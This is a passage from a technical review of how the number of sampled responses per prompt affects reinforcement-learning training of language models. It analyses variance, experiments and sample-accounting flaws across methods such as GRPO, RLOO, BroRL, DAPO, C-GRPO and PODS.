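An important difference, though, is that DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two responses, whereas GRPO gives every right response in a group equal weight until clipping begins. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) adds that GRPO compares right and wrong responses using the average of clipped probability ratios over each response, rather than the probability of the whole response. An update can therefore improve GRPO's objective without making right answers more likely relative to wrong ones.

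To explain why the contrast would reduce noise, Wu and colleagues use *control variates*, a standard technique that subtracts a correlated quantity from a noisy one so that part of the noise cancels. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of a right and a wrong response, and ρ the correlation between them. With the best multiplier c,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_+-c\,g_-)=(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(g_+).$$

The paper argues that ρ should be well above zero because both responses come from the same model and prompt. This looks wrong because, once the prompt is fixed, the policy samples the two responses independently, so their gradients are uncorrelated and subtracting one from the other adds noise. GRPO also fixes c at 1. If the two variances are equal, this would reduce variance only when ρ is above 1/2.

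A simple calculation shows when the contrast helps. Suppose the directions of different responses are equally long and at right angles, and the policy solves the prompt with probability p. RLOO's sampling noise, measured as squared error, is then (1 − p)N/(N − 1) times that of REINFORCE without a baseline. At N = 2 the factor is 2(1 − p), so the contrast reduces noise on prompts that the policy solves more than half the time and increases it on harder ones. At N = 16 it reduces noise on nearly all prompts.

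RLOO's average update is the same at every N, and extra prompts can offset the added noise of small groups, so the case for small groups doesn't depend on control variates. There is also some evidence that responses to the same prompt are redundant. *SALT* (2026) measured gradients with N from 2 to 256 and found that the effective number of independent gradients grew much more slowly than N. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a group's gradients lay mostly along two directions at N = 2, 4 and 8, as expected from a contrast between right and wrong responses. Models in that study still learned faster with larger groups, probably because larger groups estimate the contrast more accurately.

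### What two responses achieved

Wu and colleagues trained three models on about 7,500 problems from either MATH or a subset of DAPO-Math-17k. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model and training set | Untrained | N = 2 | N = 16 | Hours, N = 2 | Hours, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
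| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |

The paper reports that N = 2 keeps 98.1% of the performance of N = 16 with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% seems to combine accuracy with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (*pass@32*). Accuracy alone gives 97.4%. The untrained models already had some ability, so it is more informative to compare the improvement from training, and N = 2 achieved 94% of the improvement seen with N = 16. The average difference between the two settings was 1.0 point.

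Every run made ten passes over its problems and used 512 responses per update, either 16 for each of 32 prompts or two for each of 256. Each N = 16 run therefore sampled 1.2 million responses over about 2,300 updates, while each N = 2 run sampled 150,000 over about 290.

The learning rate was eight times as high at N = 2 as at N = 16 because Wu and colleagues scaled it with the number of prompts per batch, although the number of responses per batch was the same. The N = 16 runs took eight times as many steps at the lower rate. Wu and colleagues did not include a run with N = 16, the higher rate and only 150,000 responses. If that run had done just as well, the savings would have come from the higher learning rate rather than the smaller groups.

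In a longer run on MATH, N = 2 reached a higher test score than N = 16 in less time. This comparison is closer to a fair one, but N was not the only difference, because only the N = 2 run replaced its silent groups. On geometry problems with images and on programming, N = 2 also learned quickly relative to the time it used.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) partly replicated the result in *F-GRPO*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 39,202 mathematics problems with N from 2 to 32. All runs had the same number of prompts per batch, passes over the data and learning rate, so N = 2 again used one-eighth of the samples of N = 16, but this time made the same number of updates. Accuracy rose from 10.9 to 36.2 with N = 2 and to 38.4 with N = 16, so N = 2 achieved 92% of the improvement. This makes it less likely that the result of Wu and colleagues depends on their learning rates, but it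 still doesn't show how N = 16 would have done with one-eighth of its samples.

Training with small groups can also be unstable. Lian reports strong fluctuations in a GRPO run with N = 2 and weaker ones with N = 4 and 8.

### Problems that the model rarely solves

Two attempts at a hard problem will usually both fail, but Wu and colleagues argue that a policy can repeat the pair of attempts many times during training. If its success rate never falls below the starting value, m separate pairs are at least as likely to include a correct answer as one group of 2m attempts, and more likely if the policy improves along the way.

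That argument assumes the same total number of samples, but over the main experiment's ten passes, each problem got 20 attempts with N = 2 and 160 with N = 16. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time and does not improve has an 18% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 attempts and an 80% chance in 160.

Average pass@32 across all benchmarks was almost the same, at 57.7% for N = 2 and 57.8% for N = 16. But on AIME 2025, where all the models had low accuracy, N = 2 was behind in four of the five comparisons, by 0.7, 2.9, 3.0 and 9.6 points, and ahead by 4.6 in the other. The largest deficit was on the DeepSeek model, which started at 42.8% and reached 46.8% with N = 2 and 56.4% with N = 16. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.6 points is about three problems. The results weakly suggest a real loss on hard problems, but the smaller number of samples could explain it as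 easily as the smaller groups.

### Why unsampled answers might matter

The theory in *BroRL* concerns answers that the policy could have given but did not. It treats the policy as choosing one answer from a fixed list, with a separate adjustable number for each answer's probability. A right answer in the sample gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1 and an unsampled answer gets 0. Let Q be the total probability of all right answers, and S the probability of the sampled right answers minus that of the sampled wrong ones. After one small update with learning rate η, Q changes by

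$$\Delta Q=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(1-S)(1-Q)A_2+(1+S)\,Q\,B_2+S\big(Q\,U_2^- -(1-Q)\,U_2^+\big)\Big].$$

A₂ and B₂ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled right and wrong answers, and U₂⁺ and U₂⁻ are the same sums for unsampled right and wrong answers. Unlike the first two terms, the third can be negative.

For example, suppose one right answer has probability 0.5, another has 0.1, and 40 wrong answers have 0.01 each. If the sample contains only the less likely right answer and one wrong answer, the bracket equals 0.0036 + 0.0001 − 0.0088, or about −0.005. The policy becomes less likely to answer correctly because the update pushes down the more likely right answer, which was not in the sample. The chance of missing that answer falls from 25% at N = 2 to about 0.002% at N = 16. In general, an answer with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)ᴺ to the unsampled sums on average, which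 shrinks toward zero as N grows.

The equation covers one small step by a policy that makes a single choice, while a language model makes thousands of choices per response and shares its parameters across them. The derivation also has a problem within this simplified setting, because it weights each sampled answer by its own probability, which ordinary policy gradients do not do. RLOO and GRPO multiply the gradient of the log-probability by advantages that sum to zero within the group. In the same one-step model, such an update raises the adjustable numbers of sampled right answers, lowers those of sampled wrong ones and leaves those of unsampled answers unchanged, so to first order Q cannot fall at any N. The advantages in BroRL's training also sum to zero within each group, so the third term is a doubtful explanation for its results.

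An unsampled right answer can still lose probability, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Two papers, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Plyusov and colleagues, studied this in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were right. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 steps at each group size N, from 4 to 51,200. Larger groups raised the total probability of right answers faster, and at very large N no right answer became less likely. Because the number of steps was fixed, the largest group used 12,800 times as many samples as the smallest.

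Plyusov and colleagues repeated the simulation with a higher learning rate and measured how much of the right answers' initial probability survived. Small and very large groups preserved most of it, while groups in between concentrated the probability on fewer right answers. Only groups of N = 131,072 preserved nearly all of it. A group of 512 is still far too small for the protection that the theory predicts, because in this simulation it would miss a typical right answer 97% of the time. The exact values depend on the invented list of answers and do not carry over to language models.

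### Restarting a stalled model

*BroRL*'s practical result is stronger than its theory. *BroRL* continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps with N = 16, using 64 H100 GPUs. One run kept the old settings of 512 prompts per step with 16 responses each, and the other used 128 prompts per step with 512 responses each. Sample counts include silent groups, which the program discarded.

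| Run | Added steps | Samples (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| N = 16 | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| N = 16 | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| N = 512 | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| N = 512 | 134 | 14.1 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| N = 512 | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

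After 98 hours, the N = 512 run had beaten the N = 16 run's best score on each test by 0.5 to 0.6 points. It had used 27% less time than the full N = 16 run and only 8% more samples, so extra sampling cannot explain much of the lead. NVIDIA's later post *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the N = 512 run, continued to 419 steps and 394 hours, scored 63.66, 56.64 and 63.40. No N = 16 run of that length exists for comparison. The final model's responses were slightly shorter than the N = 16 model's, so longer responses do not explain its higher scores.

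Generation ran at 72.4 responses per second with the large groups and 36.5 with the small ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to fuller use of the GPUs and to reusing stored calculations for the shared prompt. Dividing total samples by total hours gives a smaller advantage of 47%, partly because the program kept 62% of the responses at N = 512 and only 41% at N = 16, so the large groups left more to train on. Much of the speed may also come from the batch size. A step with 4,096 prompts and 16 responses each would keep the GPUs just as full, although it would reuse fewer of the prompt calculations.

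That missing run is also the main weakness of the comparison. Raising N to 512 while cutting the prompts to a quarter made the batch eight times as large, at 65,536 responses. The team then raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. The larger batch or the higher learning rate might have helped a stalled model without any change in N. According to the gradient-noise formula, it is better to spread a batch of this size over more prompts, such as 4,096 prompts with 16 responses each. The constants may be different for a model this far into training, but that split is the obvious alternative to test.

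Liu and colleagues also compared the two policies on more than 10,000 test problems after about 140 hours of training each. Large groups scored 0.33 percentage points higher, with a p-value below one in a million. Each policy was trained only once, so the p-value reflects variation between problems but not between training runs. Liu and colleagues tested no group size between 16 and 512, which they list as a limitation.

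### How both results can hold

The two studies' results conflict less than their recommendations do. Neither study compares 2 responses with 512, and the differences they found are similar in size. Wu and colleagues' score fell by 1.0 point when they moved from 16 responses to 2, which they consider a small loss for using an eighth of the samples. Liu and colleagues' score rose by about 0.6 points when they moved from 16 to 512 with a similar amount of compute for sampling, which they consider meaningful because the model had stopped improving.

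The stage of training probably explains much of the rest. The models in the two-response study started with an average accuracy of 22% and had much room to improve, so even noisy updates were useful. The BroRL model had already trained on at least 24.6 million responses, more than 160 times as many as an N = 2 run sampled in total. If noise had stalled it, a larger batch would help. This is consistent with the sweeps by Cheng and colleagues, in which the best N rose with the budget. Even the ICML summary of *BroRL* recommends large groups mainly when ordinary training has stalled.

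Difficulty also changes during training, because the prompts the model has not yet mastered may need many attempts. In the BroRL run, 38% of the responses still belonged to silent groups at N = 512. Large groups can help with these prompts, but so can returning to them repeatedly with small groups.

Plyusov and colleagues offer another explanation, based on rare ways of reaching a right answer. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time, and a tenth of its right answers use an unusual method. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses the unusual method is 45% at N = 2, 71% at N = 4, 66% at N = 8 and 19% at N = 32. Very small groups are often silent and so change the policy less, while large groups usually include the rare method. Groups in between would do the most damage to variety. Their sweep on Qwen2.5-7B shows this pattern in pass@256, the share of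 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts:

| N | Accuracy | Pass@256 | Pass@256, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |

More training at larger N cannot explain the whole pattern, because N = 32 had the highest accuracy and still kept more variety than N = 8. But the dip is sensitive to other settings. At N = 8, lowering the learning rate by about a third raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2, nearly as much as quadrupling the group size did. The calculation also covers only one group at a time, while the same number of responses could form either 16 groups of two or one group of 32.

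Other results don't show the same dip. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a method related to GRPO, for 8,000 updates at each group size. From N = 4 to N = 16, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 1.9 points, improving with each increase in group size. This agrees with the losses on AIME in the two-response study, though the larger groups again trained on more responses.

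The effect of group size (N, the number of responses sampled per prompt) can depend heavily on the task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one task's score hardly changed between N = 8 and N = 16 (0.17 and 0.18), so an experiment that stopped there would have missed the rise to 0.65 at N = 64. The score then fell to 0.55 at N = 128. On a second task, the score rose from 0.53 at N = 8 to 0.63 at N = 32 and then levelled off.

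When the batch size is fixed, N = 16 may be close to the best choice. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared GRPO's update with a reference gradient computed from a much larger sample. In mathematics, the cosine similarity at N = 16 was within 0.02 of the similarity at the best group size, for every batch size tested. This supports the suspicion that BroRL gained more from its larger batch than from its larger groups. However, the measurements came from the start of training and from step 140, and the result may differ for a model that has stalled after 3,000 steps.

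## Experiments that vary the number of responses by prompt or discard some

A sweep over N gives every prompt the same number of responses, although the policy almost always solves some prompts and almost never solves others. Several methods therefore vary N between prompts, or sample many responses and train on a few. Researchers report savings for most of these methods, but their size depends on which samples were counted.

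### Replacing silent groups

*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced *dynamic sampling*. The program samples N responses to each prompt in a batch, scores them and discards the silent groups. It repeats this with new prompts until the batch is full, then updates the policy.

The team started from GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with N = 16 and 512 prompts per batch, and added five techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five.

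But dynamic sampling needs extra samples to fill a batch, as Lian also points out. If half of all groups contribute nothing to the gradient, getting 512 mixed groups takes about 1,024 prompts. An ordinary batch of those 1,024 prompts would give the same update apart from a constant factor. Dynamic sampling therefore acts much like increasing the batch size as more groups stop contributing to the gradient. A fair baseline would use the same number of samples for larger batches or more steps, but the published ablation lists no such run.

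*DAPO* argues that the extra samples need not slow training, because the slowest responses determine the generation time. This holds for responses generated together, but each refill round has to wait for its own slowest response.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, give the average number of samples needed for one mixed group when the policy succeeds with probability p:

$$\frac{N}{1-p^N-(1-p)^N}.$$

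At p = 0.1 this is 11.6 for N = 4, 14.0 for N = 8 and 33.1 for N = 32. The actual number also depends on the program. Deng and colleagues built on one that requested another 512 samples whenever a batch was short, even if the batch needed only about 26.

### Learning from silent groups

Deng and colleagues train robot policies in simulation, where a prompt is a scene with an instruction and a response is one attempt at the task. Instead of discarding silent groups, they add a small quality score to the reward:

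$$r=\text{success}+0.2\,q,\qquad 0\le q\le 1.$$

In the main runs, q falls as the robot hits other objects harder. Every success still scores higher than every failure, but eight failures now usually have different rewards. The runs use RLOO to compute advantages, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale even these small differences up to a standard deviation of one.

With N = 8 and five seeds per setting, the method needed 22% to 56% fewer attempts across tasks, including discarded ones, to match the best success rate of ordinary GRPO with dynamic sampling. The reduction was largest for lifting a pot, where the baseline initially discarded 70% of its batches.

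The team then compared N = 8, 16 and 32 with 512 generated attempts per update. The quality score's advantage was largest at N = 8, smaller at 16 and nearly gone at 32, so the score mostly compensates for a small N. This pattern is consistent with the advantage coming from silent groups, whose share at p = 0.1 falls from 43% at N = 8 to 19% at 16 and 3% at 32.

Breaking ties is not enough by itself. When a random number replaced q, the policy never matched the baseline's best score on the pot task, although it matched the baseline's best score on another task with up to a third fewer attempts. Groups with no successes train the policy only to move more cleanly, which helps it succeed only if cleaner movement is associated with success. Deng and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it may well not hold outside robotics.

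### Giving noisy prompts more samples

Rollout-GDRO, a method from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, keeps the average N at 4 but moves samples between prompts:

1. It tracks how often at least one of eight responses to a prompt was right in recent steps.
2. It sorts the prompts into bins by this record.
3. It chooses an N for each bin and charges a price for every response. The price rises when the average N exceeds the budget and falls when the average is below it.

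The theory behind it is a classical result from survey sampling. If v_b is the noise from a single response in bin b, and q_b is the bin's share of the prompts, the least noisy allocation with an average of N̄ responses is

$$N_b=\bar N\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

Suppose two equally common bins have noise of 1 and 9. With N̄ = 4, they should get 2 and 6 responses, which lowers the total noise by 20% compared with 4 each. Giving every prompt 5 responses would lower it by the same amount, so even when noise differs ninefold, varying N helps only as much as sampling 25% more responses. The program also never measures v_b. It uses the average loss in each bin to learn which N to choose, so the formula mainly explains the motivation for the program, not how it works.

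On three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 5.4 to 6.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO at N = 4. These scores come from each run's peak checkpoint, which tends to exaggerate them. If the eight responses used for the difficulty record are sampled in addition to the four used for training, the method samples 12 responses per prompt, compared with the baseline's four.

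A companion method in the same paper kept N = 4 for every prompt and multiplied the advantages on hard ones. It gained 4.9 to 7.4 points, about as much as Rollout-GDRO. Much of Rollout-GDRO's benefit may therefore come from giving hard prompts more influence, which can be done without changing N.

### Stopping when the answers agree

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of responses, N, depend on the responses themselves. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets thresholds from past errors. The method first samples 32 responses to each of 200 held-out problems with known answers. For N = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it measures the share of responses whose answer was more common than the right one. It then sets a threshold for each N that the right answer would pass on a chosen proportion of problems.

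During training, the program samples two responses to a prompt and keeps every answer that passes the threshold. If only one answer remains, it stops. Otherwise it continues to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 responses. It recalibrates the thresholds every 50 steps, and drops silent groups before the gradient pass. (Programming tasks use the position of the first working solution instead, since no two programs are identical.)

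The main runs trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 steps with four prompts per step. The table shows results on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with sample counts calculated from these settings.

| Setting | Training samples | Calibration samples | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 9,600 | – | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| N = 10 | 12,000 | – | 53.1 | 4.2 |
| N = 32 | 38,400 | – | 54.8 | 11.7 |
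| N = 64 | 76,800 | – | 55.1 | 22.8 |
| N = 128 | 153,600 | – | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| C-GRPO | 15,400 | 38,400 | 57.2 | 3.8 |

C-GRPO averaged 10.4 responses per prompt by the end of training and scored 4.1 points higher than a fixed 10 responses per prompt. On MATH-500, where it averaged 15.9, it scored 4.6 points higher than a fixed 16. With 200 to 400 test problems, each score has a standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore interpret the results as at least equal accuracy at equal compute, not a significant gain.

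The compute is equal in GPU-hours but not in samples. C-GRPO averaged 12.9 training responses per prompt over the whole run. Adding the 38,400 calibration samples brings the total to about 53,800, which is 40% more than the run with N = 32 and 4.5 times as many as the run with N = 10. The same total would allow a fixed N of about 45. Judging by the table, a run with that N would score about 55, so C-GRPO would still be at least as accurate, but it doesn't save any samples.

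This overhead is so large because each step uses very few prompts. With 256 prompts per step, the same calibration schedule would add only about 5% to a run averaging ten responses per prompt. Calibration time also depends on the code. Calibration took 0.25 hours in large batches, but 36% to 47% of the training time in a short test of the released code, which calibrates in small batches.

C-GRPO's small time advantage over N = 10 comes from the gradient pass, which took 0.75 hours instead of 1.65 because C-GRPO drops silent groups. Its sampling took slightly longer (2.80 hours against 2.55, before calibration). A fixed-N run that also dropped its silent groups would probably be faster than C-GRPO.

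The strongest result comes from full fine-tuning of a mathematics model, with three seeds per setting. C-GRPO reached 88.9% on GSM8K, against 88.5% with N = 32 and 86.1% with N = 8. Its lead over N = 8 is several times the spread between seeds. By the end, C-GRPO averaged 5.8 responses per prompt. Sampling stopped after two responses for about 76% of prompts, so the rest must have averaged about 18. The comparison with N = 8 would be less favourable to C-GRPO if it included calibration samples.

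Agreement also doesn't reliably show where more samples would be useful. If the policy gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one otherwise, its first two answers match about 90% of the time. The program can then stop with a silent group, although 32 responses would include a right answer 81% of the time. The method guarantees only a loose limit on how often this happens. In the reported runs, the chance of settling on a wrong answer is at most δ for each of the five sizes, so at most 5δ overall. The initial δ on GSM8K was 0.12, which gives a limit of 60%.

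### Stopping early when building DPO pairs

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies early stopping to reward-model scores. It treats the scores for a prompt as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. After three responses, it estimates how much another would raise the best score, and continues sampling while that gain exceeds a set penalty per sample. It therefore stops early if the scores are nearly equal or the best one is already far above the others.

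Wan and colleagues used this rule to build best-versus-worst pairs from 3 to 16 responses per prompt, and compared them with pairs built from a fixed 16. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with seven rounds of DPO on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 was comparable, and the average number of samples fell during training. They call the experiment preliminary.

The two runs also ranked their responses differently. BEACON adjusted the reward model's scores for correctness, for instance doubling a positive score if the answer was right and halving it if wrong. The baseline used unadjusted scores. BEACON's better labels could have hidden a drop in performance from its smaller samples.

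The experiment also didn't test a smaller fixed N. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, best-versus-worst pairs achieved most of their gain by N = 5, so a fixed N of 5 or 8 might also have matched N = 16. The stopping rule considers only the best response, but a pair also needs a rejected one. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst responses is 1.69 standard deviations when sampling stops at three responses, compared with 3.53 at 16.

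Sampling one response at a time also leaves parallel hardware underused. In a separate test on mathematics questions, sampling in batches of eight made BEACON 2.85 times as fast but raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 19.4.

### Sampling many responses and training on a few

PODS, the method of Xu and colleagues, samples N responses but trains on only m of them, choosing the subset whose rewards have the largest variance. Some mix of the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses can always reach this maximum, because replacing a chosen response with one farther from the subset's mean on the same side never lowers the variance. When rewards are right-or-wrong and m is even, taking the m/2 highest and the m/2 lowest gives the largest variance.

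At m = 2, this selects the best-versus-worst pair but uses GRPO's loss with a group size of two instead of DPO's loss, so the pair's weight does not shrink as the policy learns to separate the two responses. The samples are also fresh, and fixed rules set the rewards in these experiments, so the scoring errors that may spoil extreme pairs are less likely.

In four single-GPU settings, PODS sampled 32 or 64 responses per prompt and kept a quarter of them, while the GRPO baseline sampled 8 or 16. PODS therefore drew two to eight times as many samples per step. In two larger settings, both methods sampled 512 responses per prompt, but PODS trained on 128 and GRPO on all 512. In all six settings, PODS reached the baseline's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. This is a fair comparison of running time, and it shows that extra samples can be worthwhile when updates are the bottleneck, but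 not that PODS needs fewer samples.

Xu and colleagues compared four selection rules on GSM8K that differed only in which m of the N sampled responses they kept. Keeping the subset with the largest reward variance worked better throughout training than keeping random, evenly spaced or only the highest-scored responses. A random subset gives the same average update as ordinary GRPO with N = m, so choosing extremes did help here. With N = 64, accuracy held up well until m fell to 4 or below, which suggests that a single extreme pair is too little. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that using more prompts with fewer responses each might bring similar gains.

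### The bias from selective sampling

Replacing a silent group with a group from a new prompt leaves the direction of RLOO's average update unchanged. Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed does not. With N = 2, a group is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), so each prompt's average update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{2p(1-p)}=\tfrac12\,\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The policy would then maximise the average log-odds of success instead of the average success rate, and a prompt with p = 0.05 would get 5.3 times the weight of one with p = 0.5.

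PODS has the same effect when N is large enough to supply m/2 right and m/2 wrong responses. Every such prompt gets equally strong contrast, whatever its success rate. If the goal is the plain success rate, the remedy is to take the average directions s̄₊ and s̄₋ from the subset but set their weight from all N responses, k of which were right:

$$\hat g=\frac{k(N-k)}{N(N-1)}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

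This has the same average as RLOO on the full group, and the gradient pass still takes less compute. It works because the program chooses at random among responses with equal rewards. With graded rewards, always leaving out the responses with middle rewards also changes the direction of the update, and a single weight per prompt cannot correct that. Xu and colleagues warn that PODS behaves like an off-policy method for this reason.

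Stopping rules cause a different bias, because when sampling ends depends on the responses. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time and the program stops at the first right answer, an average of 40% of the responses in a group are right. Using fresh samples does not remove the effect of the stopping rule, although Fayyazi and colleagues call C-GRPO's gradient unbiased for that reason. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 20% of the time, one common wrong answer 60% of the time and various rare wrong answers the rest of the time. If the program stops when the first two answers match and otherwise samples two more, the common wrong answer gets 70% of the downward push on wrong answers, slightly less than the 75% it would get with a fixed N.

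The way C-GRPO combines prompts has a larger effect. It sums the contributions of all responses in the batch, so even if N were chosen in advance, a prompt with 32 responses would count 31 times as much as the same prompt with two. C-GRPO also divides all advantages by one batch-wide standard deviation, which doesn't change that ratio. Some of C-GRPO's accuracy may therefore come from giving extra weight to prompts where the policy's answers disagree.

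The program can correct both problems by choosing each prompt's N from its record in earlier steps, as Rollout-GDRO does, and dividing the prompt's summed RLOO contributions by that N. Extra responses then reduce the noise for that prompt without changing its weight.
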